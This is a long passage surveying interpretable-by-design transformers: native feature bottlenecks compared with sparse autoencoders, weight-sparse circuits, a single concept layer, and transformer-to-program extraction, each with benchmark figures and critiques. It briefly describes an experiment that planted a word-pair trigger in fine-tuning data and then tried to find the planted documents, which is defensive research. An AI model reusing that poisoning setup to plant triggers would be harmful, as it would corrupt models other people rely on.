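In return, a reader can inspect features that the MLP blocks actually receive. Mack and colleagues compared these features with those of SAEs fitted to a dense model of about the same loss. They included a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to work without the rest. Karvonen and colleagues had found less feature absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in other SAEs. The scores are for layer 12 of the 1.3B models.

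| Test | ParityTransformer | Top-k SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| AutoInterp | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |

The lead on sparse probing is too small to mean much with only one model of each kind. The deficit on AutoInterp is larger and matters more to anyone who hopes to label the features. It exists even though Mack and colleagues added two training losses meant to make features more selective and easier to describe, which raised the model's loss by about 0.035 nats. They did not report scores for an untrained ParityTransformer, so it is unclear how much of the 0.796 comes from training.

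The absorption score is remarkable, but the fixed directions may partly explain it. In an SAE, the unit for pigs can absorb the mammal feature because training tilts the unit's output vector towards the "mammal" direction. Training cannot tilt a calculated vector, but the MLP block could still learn to treat the pig feature as if it implied "mammal". The mammal feature could then stay inactive on pigs, and a test of directions would not detect it.

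The ParityTransformer scored far below both SAEs on two of SAEBench's intervention tests. It scored 0.060 on one, where the SAEs scored 0.175 and 0.398, and 0.001 on the other, where they scored 0.080 and 0.275. SAEBench does not recommend these tests for models under 2 billion parameters, and Chanin advises against some of them altogether, so the low scores are weak evidence of a problem.

Mack and colleagues put more weight on their own intervention test, which used three behaviours whose circuits other researchers had already studied:

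- naming the right person in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"
- choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation
- completing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

Each prompt was paired with a second one that had a different answer, and the first prompt's features were then edited one at a time to bring its activation vector closer to the second's. In all three tasks, the ParityTransformer needed fewer edits to flip the answer than any of four types of SAE. Its lead was smallest on the names task, which relies mostly on attention.

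The method of counting edits favours the ParityTransformer, however. One edit to the ParityTransformer could replace an active feature with a different one. In an SAE, one edit changed the strength of a single feature, so the same replacement took two edits, one to switch the old feature off and one to switch the new one on. With at most four edits allowed, this is a large handicap for the SAE. The test of dates also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run. The ParityTransformer might still be ahead under a fairer count, but the published count does not establish this.

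The steering test pushed each model towards 100 concepts, such as "religion" or "space", and GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2. At best, the ParityTransformer averaged about 0.23 for the presence of the concept and the SAE about 0.18. Both scores are low, since the judge's instructions gave 0.5 for "very subtle hints". The models differed more clearly in fluency, which fell much more slowly in the ParityTransformer as the steering got stronger, probably because each later bottleneck keeps only 48 features and so discards much of the disturbance that steering introduces.

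In the last test, Mack and colleagues fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer on text in which they had planted "confidential" after "deploy" in 1,024 places. They then tried to find 100 of the planted documents among 12,800 clean ones by looking for documents with features similar to those of a prompt containing "deploy". They also fitted SAEs to the same model, which allowed a direct comparison of native and post-hoc features. The two did about equally well, with the native features strongest in later layers, but most of the documents retrieved were clean in either case. The native features had the practical advantage of already being in the model, while the post-hoc features needed a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers.

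So the experiments do not show that native features are easier to understand than SAE features. Their advantage is a guarantee that the MLP block received only these features and the length of the original vector, which the bottleneck uses to rescale its output. *Codebook Features* offered a similar guarantee in 2023, at a higher cost per feature.

### Removing connections instead

Even a perfect list of features doesn't explain the connections between them. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. In a matrix connecting 2,048 stream dimensions to 8,192 neurons,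 that would leave each neuron about two connections. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

The models learned to write Python code. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues made 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with the rest of the model held at its average activations. At equal overall loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

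The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Few interpretability results have been used to predict a new mistake, and such a prediction is better evidence of understanding than a label that fits known examples.

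The researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Some units still had several meanings, and some carried information in how strongly they activated, as the bracket signal does. More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

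A weight-sparse model takes much more computation than the ParityTransformer. Gao and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built for full matrices, so they gain little speed from the zeros when the non-zero weights are scattered. Many neurons also become inactive during training. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to close. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

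Mack and colleagues present their overhead of 8 to 14 times as a middle ground between this and post-hoc methods. That ranking is surely right, but the two estimates come from different kinds of text and different sizes of model. The ParityTransformer, which has the lower overhead, is also less inspectable because it leaves the weights dense.

### One concept layer in a large model

The largest language model with a built-in layer of this kind appears to be Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, six times as many as the largest ParityTransformer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its single concept layer, which sits between the transformer and the final step that computes a score for each possible token.

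The layer has a list of more than 33,000 concepts. Its output is the sum of concept vectors and an unlabelled remainder. Token scores are a linear function of that output, so each score splits exactly into contributions from these parts. For example, a score of 5.0 might consist of 3.0 from one concept, 1.2 from another and 0.8 from the remainder.

The concept layer makes up only 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared training runs with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that adding the layer reduced performance only slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale, while the model routed more of its predictions through the concepts. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in data and design, so this comparison is much weaker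 evidence of the layer's effect than the training runs are.

The layer adds little overhead mainly because there is only one. It shows which concepts contributed to a token, but the dozens of ordinary layers below it, which determine whether those concepts apply, are as hard to read as before. A ParityTransformer of similar depth would show what every MLP block received. The 4% also excludes the work of labelling the data. Unlike the ParityTransformer, Steerling-8B learns concepts named in advance, so Madsen and colleagues had to extract them from millions of documents and train an annotator, which labelled over a trillion tokens.

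### Who could accept the cost

For research on small models, even a tenfold overhead is affordable. Training the 1.3B ParityTransformer took about 160 hours on a B200 processor and cost about $640, and Mack and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would cost about $2,200. For a company whose ordinary training run costs $10 million, multiplying that cost by eight would add $70 million and probably still produce a weaker model than the same money could have bought.

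Fitting SAEs to the finished model is far cheaper. Mack and colleagues trained all their comparison SAEs in about 64 processor hours, at a cost of $256. Each SAE in the retrieval experiment was trained on about 82 million tokens, or 0.4% as many as the model was. Running the model takes no extra computation until someone wants to inspect it. The method also works on models that other people have trained. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and used some of the features to make the models refuse requests.

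SAEs require smaller sacrifices than built-in bottlenecks, but they support weaker conclusions. If an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model may not represent the bridge separately, or the SAE may have missed it, as *TopK Language Models* (2025) points out in arguing for built-in top-k layers. SAEs for successive versions of a model also learn different features, which makes it hard to follow one feature through training. Built-in units keep their places from one version to the next, so people studying how models learn have a good reason to accept the larger sacrifices. An operator who has to account for the decisions of a small model for a narrow task might have a good reason too. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues that all AI systems should be built to be auditable, though Adebayo heads Guide Labs, which sells such models.

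Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading model with sparse weights. They suggest building readable models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and looking for the same circuits in dense models. They also propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. This sparse model would need less compute because it would only have to cover an important subject, such as deception or refusal.

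In a first test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sending the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model.

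## Can a transformer with discrete parts be written out as a program?

Replacing a whole network with code is more ambitious than labelling its units. A person can run the code, step through it in a debugger and, in small cases, check it on every possible input. Koul and colleagues did something similar when they turned recurrent policies into finite-state machines. But a transformer uses the whole sequence so far at every step instead of carrying one memory state forward, so a table of states is not a natural way to describe it.

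RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its "select" operation compares items at different positions, as an attention head does, and "aggregate" collects values from the selected positions. Other operations act on each position separately, like an MLP block. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Turning an ordinary trained transformer into a program is harder, because it may not correspond to any short program.

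### Named variables and matching rules

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict the network so that it can be converted to code. The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables, most of which have a fixed set of possible values, such as the letters a to e or the positions 0 to 7. Each attention head or MLP block appends new variables to the list instead of adding its output to the existing values, so the variables never overlap.

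An attention head reads one variable at the current position and compares it with another variable at all other positions. A matching rule pairs each value of the first variable with one value of the second, for example "at position 3, look for position 2". The head finds the nearest match and copies a third variable from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the start of the sequence. Some heads count the matches instead. The MLP blocks are lookup tables that take two variables and return a new one.

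Training determines which variables each part reads and what the rules and tables contain. Gumbel-softmax lets the network blend the options at first, and the temperature then falls from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the result to Python, where each head becomes a function made of "if" statements. The program computes the same function as the network with those options fixed.

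The last step stays continuous. Each variable raises or lowers the score of every possible answer according to learned real-valued weights, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

### Reversing a sequence

Two heads and one lookup table are enough to reverse a sequence. Suppose the input is "c a b", with a start marker at position 0 and an end marker at position 4.

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
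|---|---|---|---|
| Input letter | c | a | b |
| A head copies the position of the end marker | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A table subtracts the current position | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A head copies the letter from that position | b | a | c |

A two-layer network can represent this program, which Friedman and colleagues adapted from Weiss and colleagues, but gradient descent could not find the attention rules. On sequences of up to 16 tokens, a network trained from random starting weights got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set by hand what each part reads and how the heads match positions, then trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When training also had to find the last head's matching rule, accuracy was 40% at best.

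A larger network did learn to reverse sequences of up to eight tokens, with three layers of eight heads each. These are the best programs for each task, with the number of lines before and after automatic simplification:

| Task | Tokens correct | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each item's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the items that occur equally often | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
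| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank items by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

The bracket tasks used sequences of up to 16 tokens and the others up to eight. Longer sequences need variables with more values, which makes programs grow quickly. A table with two inputs has 64 entries if each variable has eight values, and 256 if each has 16. Accuracy also fell on larger problems. In the hardest setting, with 16 symbols and 16 positions, Transformer Programs were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers.

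The code can also be readable line by line without containing a recognisable algorithm. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 at the early positions, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 at the later ones. The program sorts short lists by combining many such rules of thumb.

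### What checking the code reveals

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new Transformer Programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. The best program for ranking items by frequency got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of whole answers. For adding numbers of one or two digits, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

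One program that counts occurrences got every test answer right, but when given seven 4s, it answered "six" at every position. The code shows that a head correctly counts seven 4s, but the list of possible answers stops at six because no training example had the answer seven.

Lee and colleagues then ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven items. It got 42 wrong, all of them containing an item that occurred six or seven times. After they added more examples with high counts and retrained the network from five random starts, all five versions answered every input correctly. Testing every input gives much stronger evidence than an AutoInterp score, though only for inputs of up to seven items. Sorting was harder to fix. In about 30 retraining runs, only one network got every input right.

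Checking every input soon becomes impractical as sequences get longer. A solver can search for mistakes by logical reasoning instead, but this is also slow. For the task of counting items that occur equally often, the solver took about 100 minutes to check one program on sequences of six items, and it had not finished checking sequences of seven items after eight hours.

The frequency-ranking programs show how hard it is to understand code this long. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a head that correctly counts four 4s. Without this count, 3 would take second place by 15.89 to 15.80. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so 4 takes second place as well as first. Discrete variables make each step of the program clear, but real-valued weights still combine dozens of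 them into one decision. Lee and colleagues explained this one error but could not work out the full ranking method of the program, which has 2,145 lines and 96 learned components.

### Losing accuracy when the choices harden

A network can work well while its choices are blended but fail when it must pick a single option for each choice. In one addition run, the blended network got 90.5% of whole answers right after 71 passes through the data, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2%. Further training with falling temperature gave a final score of 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent items, all five networks scored above 99.89% while their choices were still blended, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

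Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make this transition smoother by gradually replacing Gumbel-softmax during training with a function that can set unlikely options to exactly zero. They also made the attention heads more flexible. On the task of counting equally frequent items, token accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%. But Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.4% with the original method, so the low baseline may have been an unlucky run. For frequency ranking, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. However, when Lee and colleagues implemented the changes, average accuracy on that task fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

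Some correct programs need very large lookup tables, which better training would not fix. Lee and colleagues hand-coded a two-layer program for frequency ranking, but the size of its lookup table grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of different items. With N = 8 and V = 6, the table has about 262,000 entries. They do not claim that this is the smallest possible solution.

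### The Discrete Transformer

Formulas can replace many such tables. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which keeps a list of separate variables, but each variable is a real number. The model makes discrete choices about which variables each component reads and which position each attention head copies from, while its arithmetic stays continuous. Each MLP block consists of very small networks that usually take two numbers and return one, so a short formula can often describe what each network does.

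Zhang and colleagues recover the program in three steps:

- They test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window.
- For each small MLP network, they use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs.
- They work backwards from the final answer, substitute these descriptions for the variables, leave out variables with very small weights and simplify the result.

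One task is to report whether exactly one of the last two digits, x and y, is a 1. The extracted program computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying this out gives x + y − 2xy, apart from small rounding errors. The result is 0 when both digits are 0, 1 when they differ, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. This rule is hard to recognise in the original code, but the simplified formula is easy to check.

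Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer with published results for MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks. MIPS converts the network's hidden state to whole numbers, so it is unsuitable for tasks that need fractions. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer's programs were perfect on 20 and MIPS's were perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer's other four programs scored 99%, 98%, 67% and 2%. It also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, with small errors.

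The main advance is the wider range of tasks, not better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules basic arithmetic operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so the remaining tasks suited the method. The extracted formulas only approximate the network, so they could be wrong about inputs that nobody tested, as could automata extracted from ordinary recurrent networks. The Python version of a Transformer Program, by contrast, matches its network exactly.

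Program length depends on the size of the network as well as the task. A one-layer network for adding the last two numbers gave 22 lines of code, while a four-layer network for the same task gave 78 because several parts learned the same operation. A small penalty on the output weights reduced the four-layer network's program to 22 lines.

Zhang and colleagues could also influence which algorithm the network learned. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers, but when they removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly.

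Restricting each MLP to two inputs limits what a small network can compute. A two-layer version failed to learn to tell whether the last three digits contained an odd number of ones, but succeeded when each MLP could read three inputs. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

Discrete parts may not be necessary for extracting a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with small transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrote each one as a program with a separate variable for every path through the network, then removed everything that had little effect on the answers. For a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which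 count the letters and pick the most common one.

An extraction counted as successful if the program gave the same full answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network, trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens, generalised to sequences of up to 150, and failed on the three where the network did not. On formal languages, such as sets of correctly nested brackets, it succeeded for nine of the 14 that the networks generalised on and for none of the other three.

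At each step, the sorting program finds the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote, so 10, 15, 4, 9 becomes 4, 9, 10, 15. It is much easier to follow than the rules of thumb in the Transformer Program, even though the network had no discrete parts. The longer sequences may explain the difference, because rules tied to particular positions can sort eight tokens but are little use for 150.

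However, a line in these programs can contain a large matrix of real numbers. A matrix that compares every pair of tokens is readable for a few dozen tokens, but it would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. A 90% match can also leave many answers unexplained.

Programs of this kind may become easier to check automatically. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses existing model checkers to verify programs in C-RASP, a related language based on counting. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their language can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

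### The gap to natural language

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to label names in news articles as people, places or organisations. Their program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. Part of the program is easy to understand, such as the rule that a preposition like "at" makes the next word more likely to be a place. But the program describes each word with four learned variables of 32 values each, and one of these values covers "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper", which have no obvious concept in common.

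On three of four text classification datasets, the programs were 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that ignores word order. On the fourth, where the task is to sort questions by type, the programs reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for the baseline. None of these tasks required the programs to write text.

Researchers have so far extracted rules for parts of an actual language model. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to the attention heads of GPT-2 small and looked for word patterns that activate each feature. One feature fires on "then" after an earlier "If". About 100 such rules described most features well, but the rules worked less well in later layers. More than a quarter of the features also seemed to need rules for when not to fire. For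 example, "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city might make "English" more likely, but not if the city is Montreal.

The researchers tested 100 features from each of the model's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, that comes to 1.44 million rules for this sample alone, not counting any for the MLP blocks. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole language model can be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They think it more plausible that such models contain short programs for particular tasks, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it.
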